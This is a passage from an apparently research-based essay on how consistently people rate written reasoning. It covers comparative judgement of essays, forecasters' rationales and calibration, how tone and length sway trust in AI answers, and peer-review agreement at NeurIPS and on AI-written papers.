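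Raters who see two texts side by side may be more tempted to judge by length, since they can see the difference before reading. *Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts* (2022) compared three ways of rating 130 texts that Belgian 16- to 19-year-olds wrote about zoos and voting at 16. In pairwise comparison, 132 university students chose the better of two texts. In holistic rating, a researcher and a language teacher gave each text an overall score out of 10. In analytic rating, they added up points for elements such as a claim, a counterclaim and a rebuttal.

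| Method | Reported reliability | Variance in scores explained by length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.83 | 28.9% |
| Holistic rating | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Analytic rating | 0.98 | 2.6% |

Length explains more of the variation in pairwise scores than in holistic scores, partly because pairwise scores are more reliable and length can't explain random error. Dividing the percentage explained by each method's reliability gives about 35% for pairwise comparison and 18% for holistic rating. The remaining gap could be due to the method or to the raters, who were mostly students for one method and two people trained for the study for the other.

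Analytic rating was the most reliable method and the least affected by length, but it isn't necessarily the best measure of reasoning. Its rubric prioritizes an argument's structure over its content, which invites the same box-ticking as ODNI's scale, and its scores agreed only weakly to moderately with those from the other methods.

Experienced examiners seem less swayed by length. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied 150 GCSE English essays that examiners had both marked and compared. Very short essays scored badly under either method, and very long ones scored no higher than those of average length. The link between length and score was about the same for both methods.

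### Reliability in education

Advocates of comparative judgement in schools often cite very high reliabilities. These figures are for a scale built from all the raters' choices, so they resemble the ICC for an average of many raters, not for a single rater.

The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

Scale separation reliability (SSR) is (SD² − MSE) / SD², where SD² is the variance of the texts' scores on the Bradley–Terry scale and MSE is the average squared standard error of those scores. With a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 1, SSR is 0.75. A more direct way to measure reliability is to split the raters into two groups at random, build a separate scale from each group's choices and correlate the two scales.

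Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated scale separation reliability (SSR) and split-half correlation for 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. Most of this gap arises because each half uses only half of the choices. Correcting for that with the Spearman–Brown formula raises 0.79 to 0.88. But SSR can still be misleadingly high. In one study with nine novice raters, it was 0.76 even though the two halves correlated at only 0.26.

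Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.80, which usually takes ten times as many comparisons as there are texts. Each comparison involves two texts, so each text appears in about twenty comparisons. For 100 texts, this means 1,000 comparisons, about a fifth of all possible pairs. An earlier meta-analysis they cite estimated that a reliability of 0.90 requires 26 to 37 comparisons per text.

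By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 after twenty comparisons implies about 0.17 for a single comparison. The intelligence reports would have needed about seven rubric scores each to reach 0.80, compared with ten choices per text here. The materials differ too much for a precise comparison, but these figures suggest that forced choice saves effort mainly if each choice is much quicker than a score.

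More comparisons don't improve reliability much when raters have different preferences. In three of the datasets, members of the public chose between samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza, and SSR stayed below 0.8 even though each item appeared in over 100 comparisons.

Benton and Gallacher doubted that comparison improves judgement. They used the marks that 17 examiners had given the GCSE essays to simulate the choices in a real comparison exercise. For each pair of essays that a judge had compared, they looked up one examiner's marks for both and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, settling ties at random. They then fitted the same kind of model to these simulated choices and checked how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' other results in English.

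| Scores based on | Correlation with English coursework | Correlation with English literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner's mark | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two examiners' marks | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Real comparisons | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Choices reconstructed from marks | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The artificial choices did about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical" about putting two essays side by side, and that the method works because it combines many judgements and adjusts for harshness. Comparing the essays took about as much examiner time as marking each one three times, but predicted other results only about as well as marking each one twice. This is a single study, and its experienced examiners already shared an idea of the standard. Comparison could help more with unfamiliar texts, for which raters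 have no settled scale.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Choosing pairs at random wastes some effort comparing texts of obviously different quality. Adaptive comparative judgement tries to avoid this by using earlier results to pair texts that seem similar in quality. Its supporters reported very high reliability from few comparisons.

But early results depend partly on luck. If raters chose at random, some texts would still win their first few comparisons. The system would then mostly match these texts with other early winners, so it would have few chances to discover that they were no better than the early losers. The two groups would stay far apart on the scale, and the SSR formula counts this spread as real differences in quality. In the example above, if pairing increased the variance of the scores from 4 to 16 while the error stayed at 1, SSR would rise from 0.75 to 0.94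 without any improvement in the raters' judgement. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 even from random choices.

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same inflation with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when raters compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays. A separate study with non-adaptive pairing gave a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

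According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Digital Assess responded by making its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. A reliability of 0.97 from an adaptive study is therefore weak evidence that raters agreed.

Marcoci and colleagues tested another way to reduce the number of comparisons, which inserts each new text into a ranking by comparing it with a few texts already there. This relies on transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Ranking 100 texts this way would take about 1,993 judgements with three novices judging each pair, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 with those from comparing all pairs. The correlation fell to 0.58 with a single novice and 0.47 with a single expert, because one bad choice can put a text in the wrong part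 of the ranking.

The experts' choices were transitive for 90% of sets of three texts and the novices' for 74%. Choosing at random would give 75%, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three texts are circular. The novices agreed on individual pairs more often than chance, so they weren't choosing at random. But if the paper counted sets in the ordinary way, the novices' choices give little support to the assumption that the rationales had a single order.

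### What a forced choice leaves out

Choosing the better of two texts doesn't show whether either is good. In the opening example, A would still score 0.69 if all three arguments contained the same fatal error. On the Bayesian problem, most comparisons had to produce a winner even though both answers were wrong. In a blind comparison of AI and human work, the AI system's text can therefore win even when neither text is fit to use.

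One solution is to mix in anchor texts of known quality, as examination boards do when they train examiners. If an argument loses to an anchor that experts consider barely acceptable, that is a reason to reject it, however it ranks among the other arguments. But for conceptual questions, someone first has to decide which anchors are acceptable, and this requires the absolute judgement that comparing texts was meant to avoid.

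Raters also can't report that two texts are equally good. Marcoci and colleagues suspect that some of their raters had to guess between similar rationales, and that allowing ties would have greatly increased reliability. But allowing ties would also have made the method less efficient, because a tie gives less information about how the texts rank. The artificial choices in Benton and Gallacher's study had a similar problem, because the winner was random when two texts had equal marks.

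The record of an expert's choice between two texts doesn't include the reason for it. The expert might have preferred one for its logic, its clarity or an answer they knew was right. Asking for a short explanation recovers some of this information. In *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (2022), 64 raters made 2,599 choices between argumentative texts by Flemish students and explained almost all of them. They mentioned the argumentation in 57% of cases, organisation in 56%, language use in 23%, and layout, a category that included length, in 17%.

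The raters fell into four types: those who typically mentioned few aspects of a text, those who mentioned many, those who paid particular attention to sources, and those who paid particular attention to language. All four types concentrated on argumentation and organisation, so their pooled choices probably reflected broadly shared criteria. But over 40% of the explanations didn't mention the argumentation, and people may not know or admit that length influenced them.

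## Forecasters' written reasons and stated confidence

The study of puzzles with known answers let researchers check whether raters had preferred the more accurate rationale. Forecasting tournaments allow the same check on a much larger scale. Participants estimate the probability of future events, such as a missile test or a change of government, and often add a short rationale. The organisers score the probabilities once the outcomes are known. The results show how well a reader can tell from a rationale whether its author weighs alternatives and is well calibrated.

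### Why one text cannot show calibration

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, because a single claim is either right or wrong. Suppose a writer attaches 80% confidence to every claim and is either calibrated, and so right 80% of the time, or overconfident and right 70% of the time. If one claim comes true, the odds that the writer is calibrated rise by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14.

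With more claims, a reader could set a pass mark about halfway between the two expected scores. The table shows how often that pass mark would give the wrong verdict.

| Resolved claims | Pass mark | Overconfident writer passes | Calibrated writer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 32% |
| 50 | 38 | 22% | 19% |
| 100 | 76 | 11% | 13% |
| 200 | 151 | 5% | 5% |

Telling the two writers apart with 95% reliability therefore takes about 200 resolved claims. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. Ten forecasts about the same election would tend to be right or wrong together, so they would provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts.

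The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is:

BS = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.22, and one who always says 70% will average 0.21. Honest probabilities do best in the long run, but the 0.01 advantage here is small compared with the effect of luck on any one score.

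The Brier score also rewards discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can tell which is which will average 0.17. A forecaster who says 70% every time is just as well calibrated but less informative.

An organisation can measure its calibration by pooling forecasts from many texts. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, 2,013 of which used terms such as "likely" that the researchers could convert into numbers. These forecasts were very well calibrated overall, though somewhat underconfident.

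### Coding whether a writer weighs alternatives

A single text does show whether its author discusses more than one point of view. Psychologists measure this with integrative complexity, which Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, define by two components. Differentiation means recognising different dimensions of an issue or different perspectives on it. Integration means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off. Coders score passages from 1 to 7, as in these invented examples about economic sanctions:

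| Score | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a single view | Sanctions will fail, because governments never give in to foreign pressure. |
| 3 | Differentiates | Sanctions weaken the economy. On the other hand, they let the government blame foreigners. |
| 5 | Also integrates | The more sanctions hurt the public, the easier it is to blame foreigners, so harsher sanctions may achieve less. |
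| 7 | Explains the connections with a broader principle | Sanctions work when the people they hurt can remove the leader, which is why hardship divides some governments and unites others. |

The even scores are for passages that fall between two odd scores. Phrases such as "on the other hand" suggest a score of 3, but coders are not allowed to rely on them alone.

Coders qualify by reaching 85% agreement or a correlation of 0.85 with an expert, usually after a workshop of up to two weeks. People can also train themselves with practice passages and then take a test. The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005) sets the same 0.85 minimum for the test and for agreement between independent coders in research.

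This is far better than the 0.37 that single raters achieved with the US intelligence rubric, partly because coders look for a few defined features rather than judge whether the argument is good. Also, people who can't reproduce the expert's scores don't qualify as coders. The percentage standard can also be easier to meet than it sounds, because in most studies using the original sentence-completion test, most scores were between 1 and 2.

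Complexity depends on the topic as well as the writer. When people took the test twice, their scores correlated in the 0.80s to 0.90s if the topics came from the same domain, but only in the 0.40s to 0.70s if the domains varied. Someone who weighs alternatives when writing about trade may not do so when writing about ethics.

A high complexity score doesn't show that reasoning is correct. University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* states that the measure considers the structure of thoughts and ignores their content. A writer who balances two false theories will therefore outscore one who gives the single correct explanation. When the evidence strongly favours one side, a one-sided paragraph may be the better judgement. Suedfeld and colleagues also note that complexity changes with the audience and with how people want to present themselves, so a writer who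 expects to be rated could add more perspectives to raise the score. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether complexity goes with accuracy.

### What accurate forecasters write

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score the complexity of forecasters' rationales. The software separated dialectical complexity, which involves competing perspectives (more "howevers"), from elaborative complexity, which adds reasons on the same side (more "moreovers"). Automating such coding is contested, and Tetlock, Metz and colleagues (2014) discuss an early attempt in *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues*.

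The researchers also trained a program to detect comparison classes, sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which gives at least a rough frequency.

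The manuscript of *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* reports correlations between each forecaster's average score on these features and their accuracy in two datasets. The first covers 485 people recruited on Mechanical Turk for a 2019 tournament. The second has 1,948 entries, each for one forecaster in one year of the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year tournament run by US intelligence between 2011 and 2015.

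| Feature of rationales | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "seems") | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Forecasters who weighed different perspectives were more accurate in both datasets, but the relationship is weak. Even the highest correlation, 0.32, accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations may be higher in the second dataset partly because the project trained some forecasters to use comparison classes and put some in teams whose members had to justify their forecasts to each other. Both the training and the teamwork improved accuracy and changed what people wrote, so the correlations don't show that complex reasoning caused the better forecasts.

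Tentative wording is an even less dependable sign of accuracy. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied geopolitical forecasts on a public website and financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings. It found that forecasters who made a higher proportion of uncertain statements tended to be more accurate. The 2019 tournament gave a similar result, but the Good Judgment data showed almost no relationship.

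The project also tested how people respond to knowing that others will judge their reasoning. In its fourth year, it evaluated some forecasters on how well their rationales followed its training guidelines. After adjusting for other differences, these forecasters wrote about 21 more words per rationale, but their accuracy rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 from training and 0.18 from teamwork.

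### Whether readers recognise accurate forecasts

Software can find features of written rationales that correlate with accuracy even if human readers miss them. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, therefore examined ratings by other forecasters from the project's fourth year. The raters, who had already made forecasts on the same questions, saw each rationale without its probability and scored its usefulness from 1 to 5, based on a checklist of good forecasting practice. The analysis covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

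Pairs of raters agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.33. But each rationale had about eleven ratings, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of eleven has a reliability of about 0.84. This average still correlated at just 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. More raters could hardly have raised that correlation, because the judgments the raters shared had little to do with accuracy.

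The raters mostly agreed in favoring longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating, but at −0.03 with accuracy. Statements that an event definitely would or wouldn't happen were the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast after accounting for other features, but they had almost no effect on the ratings, perhaps partly because the checklist had no item on overconfidence.

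Luck also limits how well anyone can predict the accuracy of a single forecast, since even an excellent forecast of 10% will look bad when the event happens. To see how much more they could learn from the text, the researchers had GPT-4o score each rationale for sixty patterns, such as confirmation bias and statistical reasoning. They combined the scores using the weights that had best predicted accuracy in earlier seasons.

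They repeated the comparison with a newer experiment, Team Dynamics, in which participants rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. The table shows the correlations with accuracy, both for single forecasts and for forecasters with at least ten rated rationales.

| | Human ratings | GPT-4o's weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
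| Good Judgment, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Team Dynamics, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The first comparison is somewhat unfair to the human raters. GPT-4o was given the stated probability, which the raters didn't see, and its scores were weighted using past outcomes, while the raters' scores were not. Its training data may also have included the outcomes of some of the events. That wasn't possible in Team Dynamics, whose questions were resolved after the model's training data ended. There, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o's scores did, even though the raters still favoured longer explanations.

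Ratings were much more useful for judging forecasters than for judging single forecasts, because averaging over ten or more rationales reduces the effect of luck. A forecaster's track record was more useful still. In a separate comparison, accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.70, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4o's weighted scores.

Forecast accuracy rose with the Good Judgment ratings among the lowest-rated third of rationales, but not among the middle or top third. Someone could reasonably use ratings like these to screen out the weakest forecasts, but not to choose the best of several good ones.

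All these results come from short texts. The median rationale in the main Good Judgment sample was 35 words long, and those in the rated sample averaged 133 words. *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes that tournaments need thirty or more questions to identify the best forecasters, which makes it hard for anyone to spend ten hours on each. Longer analyses might reveal more about a forecaster's judgement, but researchers have few with known outcomes.

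### How tone and length affect trust in AI answers

Researchers can have an AI system sound more or less confident and see whether readers judge its answers differently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to respond either cautiously or authoritatively to requests such as how to make sloe gin. Crowd workers, who were told to use Wikipedia or Google, then checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

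| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowd workers found the fewest errors in them. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked at most about sixty answers in each tone. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

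The study also found a halo effect. When crowd workers saw a request paired with an answer to a different one, they correctly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the request, so their poor impression of the answer probably affected their judgement of the facts.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. They scored these estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained information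 about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, so the extra text made readers more confident without helping them spot mistakes.

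Most of these participants lacked specialist knowledge, and the models are now old. Experts judging work in their own field can check more of the content, so tone should affect them less. But the forecasters who rated rationales were experienced, and length still strongly influenced their ratings.

A newer experiment used moral questions, which are closer to the conceptual questions that experts rate. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people an AI system's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour in a pictured situation was acceptable. The researchers had altered some of the explanations by adding a contradiction, inventing a detail, or removing a premise or step. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing premise or step. They also reported one in 16% of the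 unaltered explanations, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses.

Confident wording reduced the odds that participants would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. This estimate includes the flawless explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms too. Trust in the system depended much more on whether participants agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82). The omissions are the most worrying result for anyone rating arguments, because a missing premise can invalidate an argument without making any sentence look wrong.

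Warning readers about uncertainty has mixed results. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), earlier research found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding errors. When the display marked uncertainty about the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

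Explanations don't always increase confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were as confident in their decisions without an explanation as with either of two types. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Whether such a change is useful depends on which answers it affects. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that statements of uncertainty should help people decide when to rely on an AI system, not just raise or lower their trust in it.

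### Expressed and warranted uncertainty

Raters using the intelligence rubric judge whether a text expresses uncertainty. They need only the text to do this, and trained raters can probably do it consistently. Judging whether that uncertainty is warranted requires evidence from outside the text, such as outcomes or independent knowledge of the subject.

How assertive an AI's explanation sounds can be almost unrelated to how certain the model is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) used an automated measure of how assertive explanations sounded. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human readers' impressions, but only 0.064 with the language model's internal certainty.

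Developers can narrow this gap. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that outputs "I am not sure" when its internal probability is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Readers' estimates became better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This worked because the questions had known answers, so the researchers could confirm that the internal probabilities were informative, which nobody can do in the same way for a conceptual question.

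Raters can still check whether the stated confidence follows from the reasons given. In the study by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, a match between a forecast and its rationale had the largest positive weight of any pattern in predicting accuracy. Nearly all rationales matched their forecasts at least partly, so the check mainly catches the few that don't match at all. It would also catch a philosophical essay in which the writer lists three serious objections, answers none of them and claims 95% confidence.

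It won't show whether a more careful essay should have stated 60% or 80% confidence. Two specialists who disagree about free will would probably disagree about that too, since each would judge the author's confidence partly by how likely they think the conclusion is.

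## Peer reviewers on papers and on AI-written research ideas

Peer review is a natural test of how consistently experts judge long pieces of reasoning. Reviewers read much longer arguments than forecasters write, usually in their own field, and conferences, journals and funders collect their scores in large numbers. The test is imperfect because reviewers also judge whether work is original and important. They are also usually untrained in reviewing, according to *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*.

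### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two independent committees review the same set of submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random. Each committee assigned a paper at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviews. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat, when there were 9,122 submissions.

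| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees decided on | 166 | 764 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| Conflicts expected by chance | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues report a 23.0% share of conflicts in 2021 because their total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The table leaves these papers out because they could not receive conflicting decisions.

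Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about the conflicting decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% said the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so agreement within a single panel can be misleading.

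The committees were even less consistent about the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists, when random choices would have produced about one.

Discussion did little to increase agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before reviewers discussed the papers and authors replied, and 0.586 afterwards. Yet *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found that at another conference, ICLR, disagreement among reviewers of the same paper fell by 9–10% after authors replied. Reviewers may therefore come to agree more with others on their panel without agreeing more with a different panel. ODNI's evaluators, who discuss their ratings of intelligence reports, could have the same problem.

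Reviewers' influence on each other may also explain why two estimates of reliability from the 2014 results differ. Cortes and Lawrence modeled each score as a combination of the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After removing harshness, they attributed half of the variance to quality and half to opinion, which gives a single reviewer a reliability of 0.50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two averages of three such reviewers should have a correlation of 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for one reviewer. The model was fitted mostly to scores from reviewers on the same committee, whose agreement may partly reflect their influence on each other.

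Neither experiment suggests that growth made reviewing less consistent. Huang reached a similar conclusion by simulating pairs of committees from the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The true rate may be higher, because the method gave 21.9% when Huang tested it against the NeurIPS figure of 26.6%.

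### What the scores predicted

Cortes and Lawrence later counted citations of the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" concludes that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and citations, and citations measure influence more than sound reasoning. Still, ratings of forecasters' rationales showed much the same pattern, identifying poor rationales better than good ones.

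Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers were more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use.

They also warn against making consistency the goal, since two committees can agree and both choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, varied mistakes may be better than always rejecting the same kind of paper. The philosopher Brad Wray similarly argues that critics of peer review overemphasize agreement between referees, according to Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*. An editor may benefit from referees who notice different problems, but someone who has only one expert's score to decide how far to trust an argument does not.

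### Agreement across journals and in philosophy

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. This ICC matches the figure for US medical research proposals and is close to the 0.37 for intelligence reports. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a journal would need eight such reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.80.

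Larger studies tended to report less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues consider reports of high agreement less credible. When they assumed that reliability was the same in every study, which gives large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. However, their method makes the average somewhat too low because it squares the nine coefficients reported as ordinary correlations, even though a correlation between two reviewers is already comparable to an ICC.

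The dispute over how to correct for chance affects peer review too. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* used an alternative to the usual kappa and found substantial agreement about acceptance but not about rejection. The referees' recommendations were not associated with later citations.

Reviewers seem to agree more about presentation than about reasoning. *Structured peer review* reports a trial at 23 journals in which reviewers of 107 manuscripts answered specific questions. They agreed at least partly on a manuscript's flow and structure in 72% of cases, and on whether the data supported its conclusions in 53%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so the gap is only suggestive.

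Finding better-matched reviewers would probably reduce disagreement only a little. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian research funders. It examined factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and most of the effects on disagreement were small.

Philosophy journals would be the closest comparison for conceptual questions, but agreement figures for them are hard to find, even for Ergo, a journal whose managing editor has written about refereeing. Researchers who study peer review have largely ignored philosophy. Philosophers often submit the same paper to several journals before one accepts it, so several referees may have judged it. But the earlier referees' opinions are not publicly available, as Ergo's Jonathan Weisberg pointed out, according to the philosophy news site Daily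 Nous. The best available figure may still be the 0.44 for a single marker of French school essays in the 1930s, which is weak evidence about professional philosophers.

A philosopher quoted in Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023) complains that referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, verdicts on an argument. He wants them to say how cogent the central arguments are and, separately, whether most other experts would agree. Editors could then check whether referees know when their opinions are unusual.

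### Whether reviewers favour results they believe

Reviewers sometimes disagree about a paper because they already hold different views on its conclusion. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views.

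Jonathan Koehler found a similar effect in 1993. Science graduate students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, gave research reports higher marks for quality when the results agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as the quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Rubrics with specific questions may therefore reduce the effect.

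One reply is that a surprising result is evidence of a flawed study. Suppose a reader thinks a study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Sound studies give the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 50%. The reader is 90% sure that an effect doesn't exist, but the study finds one. A sound study would do this with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a flawed one with probability 0.50. The chance that the study is sound therefore falls from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or 26%. If the study had found no effect, the chance would have risen to 62%. A reader with the opposite belief would draw the opposite conclusions, and both would be reasoning correctly.

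Koehler acknowledged that an argument of this kind might justify the pattern he found, but he also raised objections to it. In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, Levy defends a broader version of the argument, claiming that who wrote a paper, where it appeared and what others have said about it can all rationally affect how good it seems.

This reply applies only to flaws the reader can't see. Once a reader has thoroughly checked how a study assigned its participants, the result gives them no further evidence about that step. A philosophical argument has fewer hidden parts than an experiment, but a reader who is sure the conclusion is false still has some reason to suspect a mistake they haven't found.

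Even when the suspicion is rational, it makes the rating less useful to others. Someone who commissions a rating wants to know how well the argument works, but the rating would partly reflect what the rater already believed. If that person also asked for the rater's opinion on the conclusion, they would be counting the same belief twice.

### AI-written papers under review

AI systems now write complete research papers, so reviewers can judge them as they judge any other paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers submitted three papers by a system called The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers, while the researchers selected the most promising output at each stage. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI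 system, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three papers, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers fell short. The researchers themselves judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the higher standard of the main conference.

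One acceptance out of three AI-written papers is weak evidence of quality when reviewing is so inconsistent. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Even if each AI-written paper had only a 25% chance of acceptance, there would be a 58% chance of at least one being accepted.

Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 0.66, the same as their figure for human reviewers at NeurIPS. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans, so it would be a poor filter for weak work.

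In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), three experienced reviewers compared 72 pairs of AI-written papers. Their preferences had a rank correlation of 0.58 with rubric scores for presentation, and when the two differed, it was often because the reviewers preferred concise papers. The researchers checked separately for false statements, which a well-presented paper can easily contain.

Some reviews are partly written by AI. Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the review text at several conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and discuss novelty less than experts' reviews do. Anyone collecting expert ratings may therefore need to check that experts actually produced them.

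### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

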